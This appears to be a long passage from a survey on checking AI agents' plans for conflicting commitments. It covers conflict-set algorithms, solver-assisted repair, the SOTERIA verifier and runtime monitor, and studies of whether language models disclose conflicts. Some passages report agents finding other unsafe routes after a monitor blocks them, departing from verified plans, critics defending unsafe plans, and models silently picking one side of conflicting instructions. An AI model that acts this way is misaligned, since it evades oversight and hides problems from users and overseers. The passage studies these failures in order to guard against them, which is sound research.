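Dai and colleagues tested the system on seven scenes with four missions each, and ran every mission five times. With OpenAI's GPT-5, the system produced movements that carried out the user's instructions in 87.9% of runs. This figure measures completed missions, not how often the checks miss a conflict. The researchers also tested the system with parts switched off. In a scene about stacking blocks, GPT-5 succeeded in 85% of 20 runs with or without the check on the order of events. Its success rate fell to 45% when it couldn't replan after a failure at the later stage, and to 50% when it received error reports that didn't include what had gone wrong.

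## Finding the smallest set of commitments that conflict

A checker that reports only "inconsistent" is little help to an agent with fifty commitments. The conflict might involve two of them or thirty, and there might be several separate conflicts. If the agent dropped commitments at random until the rest passed, it might give up plans that had nothing to do with the problem. Testing every group of commitments would take far too long. A more useful checker would return a group of commitments that conflict, leaving out any that the conflict doesn't depend on.

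### Conflict sets and correction sets

A minimal conflict set is a set of commitments that the agent can't satisfy together, although removing any one of them leaves a set that it can. If B is the set of the agent's beliefs, a set C of intentions is a minimal conflict set when

B ∪ { do(i) : i ∈ C } has no model,

but has one as soon as any single intention leaves C. The lecture agent's three errands form such a set. "Minimal" means that nothing in the set is superfluous, not that every other conflict is at least as large. An agent can have one minimal conflict set with two members and another with three.

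A minimal correction set is a set of commitments that an agent can drop to make the rest consistent, where keeping any commitment in the set would leave a conflict. Van Zee and colleagues' rule is that an agent should drop no more intentions than necessary, which amounts to dropping a minimal correction set.

Suppose the lecture agent has also agreed to attend a meeting in the next room from 11:30 to 11:50. It can't attend the meeting and stay at the lecture until noon. But if it skipped the lecture, it could do everything else by leaving the meeting at 11:50, reaching the station at 12:15 and returning the car at 12:55.

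| Minimal conflict sets | Minimal correction sets |
|---|---|
| Lecture, meeting | Lecture |
| Lecture, visitor, car | Meeting, visitor |
| | Meeting, car |

Each correction set in the table is a hitting set, meaning that it contains at least one member of every conflict set. Reiter's *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987) proves a theorem about faulty devices which implies that the minimal correction sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal conflict sets.

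Any inconsistent collection of commitments contains a minimal conflict set, since one can keep removing members that aren't needed for the conflict until every remaining member is needed. Dropping a set R therefore restores consistency if and only if R contains at least one member of every minimal conflict set. The relation also holds in reverse, so an agent that knows all its minimal correction sets can work out its minimal conflict sets.

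Reiter's example is a circuit that adds three binary digits. Given 1, 0 and 1, it should output 10, which is two in binary, but it outputs 01. The conflict is among the assumptions that each of its five components works. Either one particular gate is faulty, or a second gate is faulty together with one of two others. The pattern matches the one in the table, with the first gate in place of the lecture.

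### The deletion algorithm

The simplest way to find a minimal conflict set is to remove commitments one at a time:

1. Start with a collection of commitments that has failed the consistency test.
2. Remove one commitment and test the rest.
3. If the rest are still inconsistent, leave that commitment out for good. If they have become consistent, put it back.
4. Repeat for each of the other commitments in turn. Whatever remains at the end is a minimal conflict set.

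For the lecture agent's original three errands, the algorithm runs as follows.

| Removed | Tested | Result | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | Visitor, car | Consistent | Put the lecture back |
| Visitor | Lecture, car | Consistent | Put the visitor back |
| Car | Lecture, visitor | Consistent | Put the car back |

All three are needed for the conflict. If the agent also intended to buy a newspaper next week, the algorithm would discard that intention, because the others would still be inconsistent without it.

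The algorithm needs only one pass through the commitments. If removing a commitment makes the collection consistent, any smaller part of the collection that lacks it is also consistent. The commitment must therefore belong to any conflict the algorithm could still find, so it doesn't need to be tested again. Fifty commitments take fifty tests after the first, though each test may be slow.

The algorithm finds only one conflict, and the order of removal determines which one. Suppose the agent's errands are the lecture, the visitor, the car and the meeting. If it removes the meeting first, the other three are still inconsistent, and it ends with the lecture, the visitor and the car. If it removes the visitor first, it ends with the lecture and the meeting.

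*Efficient MUS Extraction* describes deletion as the basic method modern programs use to find minimal conflict sets in propositional logic. These programs first run a solver that returns an inconsistent part of the full list. That part may include superfluous members, so the programs then apply deletion only to that part. For simple time limits, a negative cycle already provides a small inconsistent set.

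### Fewer tests when the conflict is small

Deletion is inefficient when only three of a thousand commitments conflict, because it uses nearly all of its tests to remove one irrelevant commitment at a time. QuickXplain, an algorithm that Ulrich Junker published in 2004, can discard many at once. It divides the commitments into two halves and tests the first. If the first half is inconsistent, the algorithm discards the second. Otherwise, it keeps the first half in place while it searches the second for the commitments needed to produce a conflict. It then keeps only those commitments in place while it searches the first half. Each search uses the same halving method.

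Suppose the lecture agent has its three original errands and five unrelated ones, numbered 4 to 8. The algorithm needs six tests, and deletion would need eight.

| Commitments tested | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Lecture, visitor, car, 4 | Inconsistent | Discard 5, 6, 7 and 8 |
| Lecture, visitor | Consistent | The car or errand 4 is necessary |
| Lecture, visitor, car | Inconsistent | Keep the car, discard 4 |
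| Car | Consistent | The lecture or the visitor is necessary |
| Car, lecture | Consistent | Keep the visitor |
| Car, visitor | Consistent | Keep the lecture |

For n commitments and a conflict with k members, QuickXplain needs at most about

2k × log₂(n/k) + 2k

tests. With a three-member conflict, that is about 30 tests for fifty commitments and 56 for a thousand. If every commitment belongs to the conflict, however, the limit is 2n, twice as many tests as deletion. Junker also wanted to take account of which constraints matter most to the user. The order in which the algorithm considers commitments influences which conflict it finds, so the user's priorities can determine that order.

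### How many conflicts there can be

An agent that wants to choose the best repair would like to see every minimal conflict set, but there may be far too many. Since no minimal conflict set can contain another, a classic result in combinatorics, Sperner's theorem, limits their number to

n! / ( ⌊n/2⌋! × ⌈n/2⌉! ),

which is the number of ways to choose half of n things (rounding if n is odd). For fifty commitments, this is about 126 trillion. Plans can reach the limit. If an agent has 24 euros and intends to make fifty purchases at one euro each, any 24 are affordable, and every group of 25 is a minimal conflict set. The same limit applies to correction sets.

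*Fast, Flexible MUS Enumeration* (Liffiton, Previti and colleagues, 2015) therefore recommends listing only some of the conflicts when a complete list is impractical. Ideally, finding each additional conflict should take no longer than finding a single one. A partial list is enough to show an agent that its plans are defective, but a repair that resolves every listed conflict may leave others in place, so the agent has to test its plans again afterwards.

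### Which beliefs are open to revision

The algorithms so far remove only intentions and keep the agent's beliefs fixed. Reiter similarly keeps the description of the device and the observation of its behaviour fixed, and withdraws only assumptions that components work. He notes that a diagnosis exists if and only if the fixed part is consistent. For plans, this means that dropping intentions can resolve the conflict only if the agent's beliefs are consistent.

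When the beliefs are inconsistent, as with the agent that has two dates for a cousin's wedding, the deletion algorithm discards every intention and returns an empty set, which shows that the problem is in the beliefs.

The alternative is to let the algorithm remove beliefs as well. For the lecture agent, let it remove any of the three beliefs about travel times, where removing one means allowing that the drive might take no time at all. The minimal conflict set now has five members:

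- staying at the lecture until 12:00;
- collecting the visitor by 12:30;
- returning the car by 13:00;
- the belief that the drive from the hall to the station takes 25 minutes;
- the belief that the drive between the station and the depot takes 40 minutes.

The belief about the drive from the hall to the depot isn't on the list. Even if the depot were next door to the lecture hall, an agent that went there first wouldn't reach the station until 12:40, ten minutes after the visitor had left.

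The agent can now remove the conflict by giving up any one of the five, where before it had only three options. Revising a belief can also be enough. If the agent takes five minutes off its estimate of the drive to the station, it can leave the hall at 12:00, collect the visitor at 12:20 and return the car at exactly 13:00.

An agent may skip the lecture because it prefers its other plans, but it shouldn't revise its estimate of the driving time just because it wants to return the car on time, since that is no evidence that the road is faster. When a conflict set includes beliefs, the agent should verify them, for instance by looking at current traffic. A sensible designer might keep well-supported beliefs fixed and let the agent revise only rough estimates.

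### Explaining why a planner's goals conflict

Researchers in automated planning use minimal conflict sets to help people choose among goals that they can't all achieve. *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of a system in which the user selects some goals and receives a plan that achieves them. The user can then ask why the plan leaves out another goal. The program looks for minimal conflict sets made up of the missing goal and goals that the plan achieves, then tells the user what they would have to give up. For example, to go shopping before sports, the user would have to give up taking a child to music school.

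The researchers gave 100 people each of three planning tasks. Only half of them could ask such questions. Every goal was worth a fixed number of points, and participants earned a bonus that grew with their score. Because people easily spot conflicts between two goals, the researchers designed the tasks so that most conflicts involved three or more. In the table, p is the probability of a difference in average score at least as large as the one observed if the explanations had no effect.

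| Task | Goals | Minimal conflict sets | Advantage of explanations after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering packages | 15 | 37 | Significant (p = 0.01) |
| A family's afternoon | 13 | 25 | Significant (p = 0.01) |
| A Mars rover's work | 14 | 102 | Not significant (p = 0.88) |

People with access to explanations rated their helpfulness 6 out of 7 on average. However, the researchers excluded anyone in that group who never asked a question and had no equivalent way to exclude unengaged people from the other group. This may have made the explanations look more useful than they were.

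Knowing which goals conflict doesn't explain why they conflict. *Explaining Soft-Goal Conflicts through Constraint Relaxations* (2022) looks for the smallest changes to time limits or supplies that would make the goals compatible. In one example, a rover can send data to a satellite only between times 4 and 6, and it can't deliver the data from two particular samples in that window. It could if the window opened three time units earlier or closed one unit later.

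For the lecture agent, this method could suggest that the depot accept the car at 13:05. It wouldn't suggest a drive five minutes shorter, because it changes time windows, not the durations of actions. The paper leaves durations to future work, partly because varying them would greatly increase the number of altered tasks to consider.

More recent work lets users discuss conflicts in ordinary language. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to interpret users' questions and phrase the answers, while a conventional program computed the conflicts. In the study, 131 people planned a family's afternoon. The task had 19 goals, 224 minimal conflict sets and 313 minimal correction sets. About half the participants used the language model, and the rest chose from fixed questions and got templated answers.

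| | Language model | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 65 |
| Average score (maximum 27) | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Reached the maximum | 15.2% | 13.8% |
| Questions asked, on average | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The difference in scores was not statistically significant, although people rated the language model's explanations as significantly more helpful. Those who asked the model more questions tended to score higher, which may mean only that they were trying harder. The researchers checked 100 of the questions, and the model had interpreted 91 correctly. They disabled the feature that lets users add goals in their own words, so the study doesn't show how well the model handles such goals.

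Together, the two studies suggest that people benefit from knowing which goals conflict, and that it matters less whether they learn this from a conversation or a template.

### Returning the conflict to a language model

A language model can also use a conflict set to repair an impossible request. Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, built an early system that does this for travel. GPT-4 turned a traveller's request into code for Z3, a solver that handles logic and arithmetic together. If no trip met all the requirements, Z3 returned an unsatisfiable core, a set of constraints that conflict on their own. The model then looked up information and suggested a change, which the user could accept, reject or comment on. In one case, the core involved the first flight. The model found no flights between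 the two cities and suggested a different destination.

The researchers tested this on 39 impossible requests for international trips at Christmas and 12 for trips within the United States. They simulated the users, one of whom accepted every suggestion while each of the others refused to change one particular thing, such as the budget. The table shows how often the system produced a workable trip, averaged over these users.

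| Version | Christmas trips | US trips |
|---|---|---|
| Full system, up to 20 rounds | 81.6% | 91.7% |
| Full system, up to 10 rounds | 78.6% | 85.0% |
| Without the solver's reasons | 63.7% | 80.0% |
| Without the solver, one round | 25.2% | 25.0% |

The large drop in the last row partly reflects the loss of further attempts as well as the solver. The difference between the second and third rows is a better measure of what the conflict set contributes. The conflict set raised success by 15 percentage points on the Christmas trips, but by only 5 on the much smaller set of US trips. It made little difference for users who refused to change their budget. They got a workable Christmas trip 59.0% of the time with the reasons and 61.5% without them.

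Of the 39 Christmas requests, 27 were impossible for more than one reason. A single core may reveal only one of these reasons, so the model may fix one conflict and then run into another. This may be why extra rounds helped.

Later systems use the same idea in business planning, where specialists call a minimal conflict set an irreducible infeasible subset. *OptiChat* (2025) describes repairing a model that has no solution either by removing constraints from the conflict set until a solution exists or by loosening figures such as the amount of a raw material available. *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (2025) objects that most methods look for the smallest adjustment and often neglect what the user prefers. In the lecture example with the extra meeting, skipping the lecture is the only repair that drops a single commitment, but the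 agent might care more about the lecture than about the meeting and the visitor combined.

A repair can also make a plan feasible without making it sensible. For supply chains, *OptiRepair* (2026) uses one language model to restore feasibility from the conflict set and another to correct solutions that make no business sense. Both models have only eight billion parameters, and the paper concludes that specialised training mattered more than size.

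Sometimes the right response to a conflict set is to change nothing. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) describes a system that sends a language model the exact constraints in a minimal conflict set and asks it to correct any that it mistranslated. If they all match the original problem, the model should leave them unchanged so that the system can report that no solution exists. The paper argues that a model told only that the solver found no solution is likely to abandon that answer, even when it is correct.

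Solvers can also check a language model's commitments over a conversation. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) translates each of a model's answers into a constraint and adds it to those from earlier answers. When the constraints become inconsistent, an unsatisfiable core identifies the conflicting answers. This resembles a compatibility filter that tests each new commitment against all the earlier ones together.

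Recent tests of travel assistants also require them to handle impossible requests. *TREK* (2026) contains 800 tasks in which an assistant must produce a valid itinerary or correctly explain why none exists. In *Trip+* (2026), a user may add a requirement that conflicts with earlier ones without saying which matters most. The assistant should then ask which requirement the user is willing to relax. It may say that no solution exists only if the evidence proves this and the user has authorised such an answer, for example by telling it not to ask further questions.

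## Translating a language model's plan into a form that can be checked

A solver can find conflicts only among statements in a formal language, but language models usually write their plans in ordinary English or as a series of calls to software tools. These plans have to be translated first, which researchers call formalisation. In most systems a language model does the translating, and if it makes a mistake, the solver checks the wrong plan.

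### The usual procedure

Most systems work roughly as follows:

1. A language model writes a plan, or describes a task so that a conventional planner can produce one.
2. The same model or another one translates the goals, steps and rules into a formal language.
3. A program checks the translation.
4. If the check fails, the program returns the fault to the model, which tries again until the plan passes or it runs out of attempts.

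Which language to use depends on what the program has to check. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) describes actions by their preconditions and effects. Temporal logic describes the order of events, using operators such as F ("at some point"), G ("always") and U ("until"). Program contracts state what must be true before a piece of software runs and what it guarantees afterwards.

*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical system. It starts with a PDDL file that lists the available actions, and a language model writes a second file with the starting facts and goals. The system accepts the second file only if it has no syntax errors, uses only the kinds of facts that the first file allows, and lets a planner find a plan that a validator approves. Finally, another call to a language model compares the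 file with the user's description. The model that writes the file has up to three attempts to pass.

Only the final check compares the translation with what the user wrote. A file that describes a different task could pass all the others.

### Checking a whole plan against a company's rules

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, present a system for agents that handle airline bookings, serve shop customers or work with files. Each of these jobs comes with rules. For example, an airline agent may cancel a booking only after checking that the passenger hasn't already taken any of the flights. In symbols, every cancellation c needs a check k such that

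k ≺ c, booking(k) = booking(c) and result(k) = "no flights taken",

where k ≺ c means that k comes before c. A language model drafted these formulas from the policy documents, and the researchers corrected them by hand. This took a few hours for each of the three test sets, which needed 24, 33 and 41 formulas.

The agent writes its plan as a diagram of stages, with conditions that determine which branch it takes. SOTERIA translates the plan for Dafny, a program that tries to prove that software meets its contracts. Dafny checks three things:

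- Every tool call satisfies the tool's preconditions.
- The plan can't get stuck. Some branch must always be open, and it must be possible to reach every stage.
- Every route through the plan obeys the policy.

To check the plan against the policy, Dafny keeps a log of the calls along each route. In one example, the plan looks up a booking, confirms that the customer made it less than 24 hours ago and cancels it. The final log for that route contains a cancellation but no check for flights already taken, so the proof fails. SOTERIA then reports the violated rule to the agent.

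This fault is closer to means-end incoherence than to conflict, because the agent can fix it by adding a step. Testing whether a stage can be reached is more like testing for strong consistency. Suppose a stage requires the booking to be less than 24 hours old, but the only route to it requires the booking to be more than 48 hours old. No booking can meet both conditions, so the agent can never reach that stage.

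SOTERIA also has a monitor that checks each tool call during execution and blocks any that would break a rule. He and colleagues tested the system on 207 tasks with four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They compared it with an unguarded agent and three other safeguards. The table shows how often Opus 4.6 completed a task without breaking a rule.

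| Method | Airline | Shop | Files and documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 52.0% | 46.5% | 11.6% |
| Best of the other safeguards | 56.0% | 38.6% | 9.3% |
| SOTERIA | 88.0% | 90.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers recorded no rule violations by agents using SOTERIA, but they counted violations with the same formulas that the monitor uses to block calls. If a formula were missing or wrong, neither the monitor nor the count would reveal the breach. The researchers also corrected some formulas and added others while auditing their results.

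The success rates are more informative but still call for caution. The unguarded Opus agent completed 30.2% of the file tasks if we count those where it broke the rules, more than SOTERIA's 18.6%. He et al. also ran the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three planning retries instead of eight. SOTERIA's average success rate was 50.8%, against 48.0% for AgentSpec, a rival monitor, and the margins of error overlapped.

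The researchers also added the parts of SOTERIA one at a time on the airline tasks.

| Version | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked plan | 13 | 27 |
| Plan checked by Dafny | 10 | 24 |
| Plan built from reusable parts, then checked | 12 | 22 |
| Monitor added | 0 | 0 |

Checking the plan prevented few violations on its own, partly because the model carrying out the plan can depart from it. In Bratman and colleagues' terms, the model may treat a verified plan as a recipe that it knows but hasn't adopted. In that case, a proof that the written plan has no conflicts is weak evidence of what the agent will do.

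A monitor that checks only one call at a time has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't account for what the agent will need to do later. It would let the lecture agent stay until noon and drive to the station, and would detect no problem until it was too late to return the car. SOTERIA's plan check can catch some such problems. For example, one rule requires an agent that writes a file to read it back, and Dafny checks that every route through the plan includes this step.

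*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes another problem with blocking single actions. In one study of customer-service agents, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents often found another unsafe route, and in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. SOTERIA did much better on related tasks, perhaps because a blocked agent can use the plan to find its next step, but the two studies differ too much to confirm this.

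### Using a model checker or asking the model directly

A model checker is a program that explores the states a system can reach and tests whether a formula holds. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) used a model checker called NuSMV to judge plans from PlanBench, a collection of planning problems. A language model turned each fact into a true-or-false variable, each step into a rule for changing the variables, and the goal into the temporal logic formula F(goal), which means that the plan reaches the goal at some point.

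The researchers also asked the same models to judge the plans without translating them. The model checker's accuracy figures exclude plans that received no verdict because of errors in the translation.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| No verdict from the model checker | 34.6% | 6.9% |
| Accuracy of the model checker's verdicts | 52.1% | 95.9% |
| Accuracy of the model's own verdicts | 80.4% | 99.6% |

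GPT-5 judged the plans more accurately on its own than with the model checker, and took about a third of the time. Counting missing verdicts as errors lowers the model checker's accuracy to about 89% with GPT-5 and 34% with GPT-4o. Most of the errors with GPT-5 were false alarms. The model checker rejected 6.7% of the valid plans for which it gave a verdict, but 99.4% of the plans it passed were valid.

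The model checker applies its rules correctly, so these errors presumably come from the translations. Ramani and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's translations passed even though they didn't fully reflect the original plan. Their method also turns a step's precondition into a condition on its effects, so a step whose precondition fails changes nothing. The model checker then detects the failure only if the plan needs that step to reach its goal.

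Formal checking may still be worthwhile for harder plans, or when a person needs to inspect the reason for a verdict. GPT-5 already scored close to the maximum on these problems, so the study can't show whether a model checker would do better on plans that are too long for a language model to follow. Dantas and colleagues report that existing verification systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions.

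### Hand-written rules and model critics

A system can avoid translating the plan if the agent has to choose its steps from a fixed list. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with simulated household robots. Each step is a verb and an object, such as "pick up the potato". About 250 lines of hand-written code track where the robot is, what it has found, what it is holding, which containers are open and what is switched on. Before each step, the code checks the relevant rule. For example, the robot can pick something up only if it has found an object and its hand is empty, and it can put something in a fridge only if the fridge is open.

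When a step breaks a rule, the code stops there and returns a reason. A language model then rewrites the rest of the current subgoal and leaves the other parts of the plan alone. The check doesn't call a language model and takes about 0.008 milliseconds per plan.

Across four models and 38 tasks, the check blocked 206 steps before the robot tried them. For a model that wrote its whole plan at once, the check raised the share of steps the simulator accepted by 10.7 percentage points. The gains were smaller and not statistically significant for planners that already used more structured methods. The simulator determines independently whether each step works, so this is a fair test of the rules.

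SAGE's rules cover how to carry out steps, not what the user wants. A robot that correctly fetches a cup when the user asked for a plate breaks none of them. On a separate benchmark, VirtualHome, checking the steps made plans from two small models easier to carry out but didn't make any model's plans more likely to achieve the right goal.

A second language model can also criticise the plan. Dantas and colleagues summarise a 2025 study that tried this with embodied agents, which act in physical or simulated surroundings. The critic achieved up to 90% recall and 100% precision across four models. If these figures refer to faulty steps, the best critic found nine out of ten and raised no false alarms. In 96.5% of cases, the planner and critic settled on a plan within three rounds.

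A critic can detect a fault that no rule covers, such as fetching the wrong object. But two models can agree on a plan that contains a conflict, so the 96.5% figure is weak evidence that the plans were sound. Dantas and colleagues rate the study as having a high risk of bias, and warn more generally that a model that writes an unsafe plan may defend it when asked to criticise it.

### How accurate the translations are

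Dantas and colleagues identify formalisation as the main bottleneck and report that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL on one benchmark have the right meaning. These figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) and describe just two models, both from 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 24.8% without any examples, and Google's Gemma 2 27B scored 34.2% after training on the task.

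Planetarium contains 145,918 descriptions of tasks such as stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms and painting floor tiles, each with a correct PDDL version. Two PDDL files can describe the same task in different ways, so the researchers wrote a program to compare their meanings. It adds any facts the goal implies but doesn't state, then looks for a way to pair the objects in the two files so that all the facts match.

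| GPT-4o's translations | Share |
|---|---|
| Free of syntax errors | 96.1% |
| Solvable by a planner | 94.4% |
| Correct | 24.8% |

By this strict standard, about 70% of GPT-4o's translations therefore led to a plan for the wrong problem. However, many errors had little to do with the user's request. Models often sorted objects into types, as other versions of these tasks do, although the version they were given doesn't use types. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored this mistake, so the 24.8% figure understates how often GPT-4o understood the task.

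Later systems produce more usable PDDL files, but a file can yield a workable plan and still describe the wrong problem. In *PDDLCoder* (2026), the best model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, wrote PDDL that led to workable plans for 89.6% of problems. Some other models struggled even with syntax, and Llama 4 Scout produced valid files only 6.6% of the time. *SokoBench* (2026), which uses puzzles about pushing boxes around a warehouse, found that models sometimes wrote valid PDDL for a different puzzle from the one they were given, perhaps because they lost track of the size of the map.

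Rosa and colleagues compared the files their system accepted with correct versions. The system often accepted the files, but how well they matched the correct versions varied more. Most of the tests used GPT-4.1-mini, but the researchers saw the same pattern with the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. For some tasks, the comparison allowed for different names but not for every other way of writing the same problem, so it may have marked some good translations as wrong.

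The mismatch was worst for tasks involving time and quantities. This is a problem for checking schedules like the lecture agent's, where a few minutes determine whether the plans conflict.

Translating plans into temporal logic has a similar problem. Dantas and colleagues report that leading models write well-formed formulas more than 90% of the time, but they found no study that got the share of formulas with the wrong meaning below 10% on open-ended tasks.

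### How a missing commitment hides a conflict

Suppose a language model manages the house in the earlier example of the light fitting and the report. It intends to keep the electricity off until the new light is up and to send the report from the desktop computer before then. It knows the computer needs mains power, so this conflict is latent too.

Now suppose the translation includes the goals "light fitted" and "report sent" but leaves out the commitment to keep the power off. A planner might produce this plan:

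| Step | Precondition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Switch on the mains | None | Power on |
| Send the report | Power on | Report sent |
| Switch off the mains | None | Power off |
| Fit the light | Power off | Light fitted |

Every precondition holds and the plan achieves both goals, so a validator would pass it. But the first step turns on the power while someone may be handling the wires. With both commitments included, the requirement in temporal logic would be

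(¬power U fitted) ∧ (¬fitted U sent).

The first part of the formula requires the power to stay off until the light is up, and the second requires the report to be sent before the light is up. The model would therefore have to send the report while the power is off, which it can't do. A checker using this formula would reject every plan.

This kind of omission is easy to make in basic PDDL, because its goals describe only the final state. "Keep the power off until the light is up" constrains the steps along the way, so it has no obvious place in the list of goals.

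The opposite mistake causes false alarms. If the translation required the power to stay off all day, the checker would flag a conflict even if the model planned to send the report in the evening, after the light was up.

One precaution is to list the original commitments and match each to a part of the translation. He and colleagues similarly went through each policy clause by clause to make sure their formulas covered it. Such matching would have revealed the missing commitment about the power. It is less likely to reveal a formula with the wrong meaning, unless someone also works out what the formula allows.

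### Whose beliefs the checker uses

The checker needs a description of the world to find a latent conflict, even with a perfect translation of the plan. The result depends on where that description comes from.

| System | Source of the description |
|---|---|
| SOTERIA | Tool descriptions and company policies, translated by a model and corrected by people |
| Ramani and colleagues' model checker | The problem's description, as a language model translated it |
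| SAGE | Rules that the designers wrote for the simulator |

None of these systems takes the agent's beliefs into account. They can detect factual conflicts and policy breaches, and they may happen to detect a latent conflict when the agent's beliefs match the description. But they can't identify which kind of problem they have found.

If the lecture agent underestimates the drive from the station to the depot, a checker that uses a map will correctly report that the car will be late, but the conflict is only factual. If the agent overestimates the drive, the same checker may pass the plan and miss a latent conflict.

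Most users want the car back on time, so the map is the better choice for them. The agent's beliefs matter to someone who wants to know whether the agent reasons well about what it already knows, or whether it needs better information.

To find latent conflicts, a tester could ask the agent for its beliefs and use only its answers to describe the world. For the lecture agent, the tester would record its three commitments, then ask how long each drive takes. If the agent answered 25, 30 and 40 minutes, the negative-cycle test would show that the car would be five minutes late. Since every figure came from the agent, the conflict would be latent unless the agent had already noticed it.

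*PSALM-V* (2025) comes close to this in one respect. It records a language model's current guess about each action's preconditions and effects, then shows the model this guess and a record of a plan being carried out, and asks whether the starting facts and goals are correct. It aims to produce a correct description for a planner, not to find conflicts between the model's plans and its original guess.

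A system by Guan and others, which Rosa and colleagues mention, also starts with a model's own account of the world. A language model writes descriptions of actions, and validators and people help correct them. Each correction makes the description more useful for planning but less useful as a record of what the model believed, so a tester looking for latent conflicts would need to keep the uncorrected version.

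SAGE suggests another way to collect an agent's beliefs. Bui and colleagues showed that a program can work out most of the hand-written rules, including 14 of 16 in the original simulator, from records of which actions succeeded and failed. A tester could instead ask the agent to predict whether each action would succeed, then run the same program on those predictions. These rules would describe how the agent thinks the world works, including its mistakes.

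Asking an agent for its beliefs has problems of its own. If the tester lists all the commitments and asks about the travel times in the same conversation, the agent may add up the times and discover the conflict. Asking each question in a separate conversation reduces this risk, but the agent may then say the drive takes 30 minutes in one conversation and 40 in another, which may mean it has no settled belief about the drive. If its answers contradict each other, every plan will fail the test, even a sensible one.

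An agent may also give an answer that doesn't guide its planning, like the chess player whose advice doesn't match his moves. The tester can check for this by giving the agent a simpler task that depends on the same fact, such as planning only the trip from the station to the depot. If the agent says the drive takes 40 minutes but schedules only 30 for it, the tester shouldn't assume that it used the 40-minute figure in its other plans.

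## Whether language models notice and report conflicts

Users would need external checkers less if language models noticed and reported conflicts themselves. Recent experiments suggest that many models can recognise a conflict when asked about it, but often don't report it while they work.

### Recognition and disclosure

Suppose a user gives a model the lecture agent's three errands and its travel times, and asks for a schedule. The model might do any of four things:

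- It can't recognise the conflict. Even if the user asks whether all three errands are possible, it answers that they are.
- It recognises the conflict only when asked. It writes a schedule without noticing the problem, but would answer a direct question correctly.
- It notices the conflict while writing the schedule and says nothing, perhaps cutting the lecture short to make everything fit.
- It discloses the conflict by telling the user that the errands don't fit together.

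A tester needs at least two separate conversations to tell these apart, because a question about conflicts would alert the model. In one, the tester asks whether the demands are compatible, and in the other, sets the task without hinting at a conflict.

| | Direct question | Ordinary task |
|---|---|---|
| Can't recognise the conflict | Says the demands are compatible | Doesn't mention it |
| Recognises it only when asked | Says they conflict | Doesn't mention it |
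| Notices it and says nothing | Says they conflict | Doesn't mention it |
| Discloses it | Says they conflict | Tells the user |

The two middle rows look the same, but if the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the tester may be able to tell them apart by reading it. Reasoning that mentions a late car is good evidence that the model noticed the problem, even if the answer leaves it out, while the lack of any mention is weaker evidence that it didn't. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) points out that the rationale a model gives need not reflect the computation behind its answer. An answer with a schedule that has the car reaching the depot at 13:05 also shows that the model added up the times, although it may not have compared the result with the deadline.

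The tester also needs a version without a conflict, since a model that always reported a conflict would otherwise get a perfect score. For the lecture agent, moving the depot's deadline to 13:05 would remove the conflict.

### Opposing roles in one prompt

Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, compared direct questions with ordinary tasks. They gave models two opposing roles in a single system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. The prompt gave both roles equal authority and didn't say how to choose between them. One of the eight pairs of roles was a buyer who wants to pay as little as possible and a seller who wants the highest possible price. Another was an analyst who reports every figure and an explainer who leaves figures out.

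For each pair, the researchers wrote 20 tasks, ten designed to favour each role, and one direct question about whether the model could satisfy both. They tested five small and medium-sized models: Gemma 3 12B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from Google, Llama 3.1 8B from Meta, GPT-4o mini from OpenAI and Qwen3 8B from Alibaba. Each model answered every question three times under each version of the prompt. Another language model, DeepSeek-v3.2, classified the answers.

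| Type of response | Share |
|---|---|
| Direct question: acknowledged a conflict | 72% |
| Ordinary task: stated that the roles were incompatible | 22% |
| Ordinary task: mentioned only some tension | 36% |
| Ordinary task: gave no sign of a conflict | 42% |

Every model acknowledged the conflict more often when asked about it than during tasks. The gap was largest for Llama 3.1 8B, which acknowledged the conflict in nearly all direct checks but rarely during tasks. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the most likely to raise the conflict unprompted.

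Comparing 72% with 22% probably exaggerates the gap, because the judge applied a looser standard to the direct question. An answer to that question counted if it said that the roles were in tension, while an answer to a task had to say that they conflicted or that the model couldn't satisfy both. Counting task answers that mentioned some tension raises the 22% to 58%. That figure may be too high, however, because an answer to a moral dilemma can mention a tension between duty and consequences without telling the user that the model's instructions conflict. The 72% also comes from only eight different questions, one for each pair.

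The labels also depend somewhat on which model acts as judge. Five language models labelled the same 120 responses, and their average agreement on whether a response declared a conflict was 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Lee and colleagues describe the acknowledgement labels as more sensitive to the judge than the main results about how models settled the conflict.

The model took one side in 45% of task responses, blended the two roles in 30%, and answered from each in turn in 23%. It refused or asked which role to follow in only 2%. The side it took depended on the pair of roles. With the buyer and the seller, 48% of all responses took the buyer's side and 14% took the seller's.

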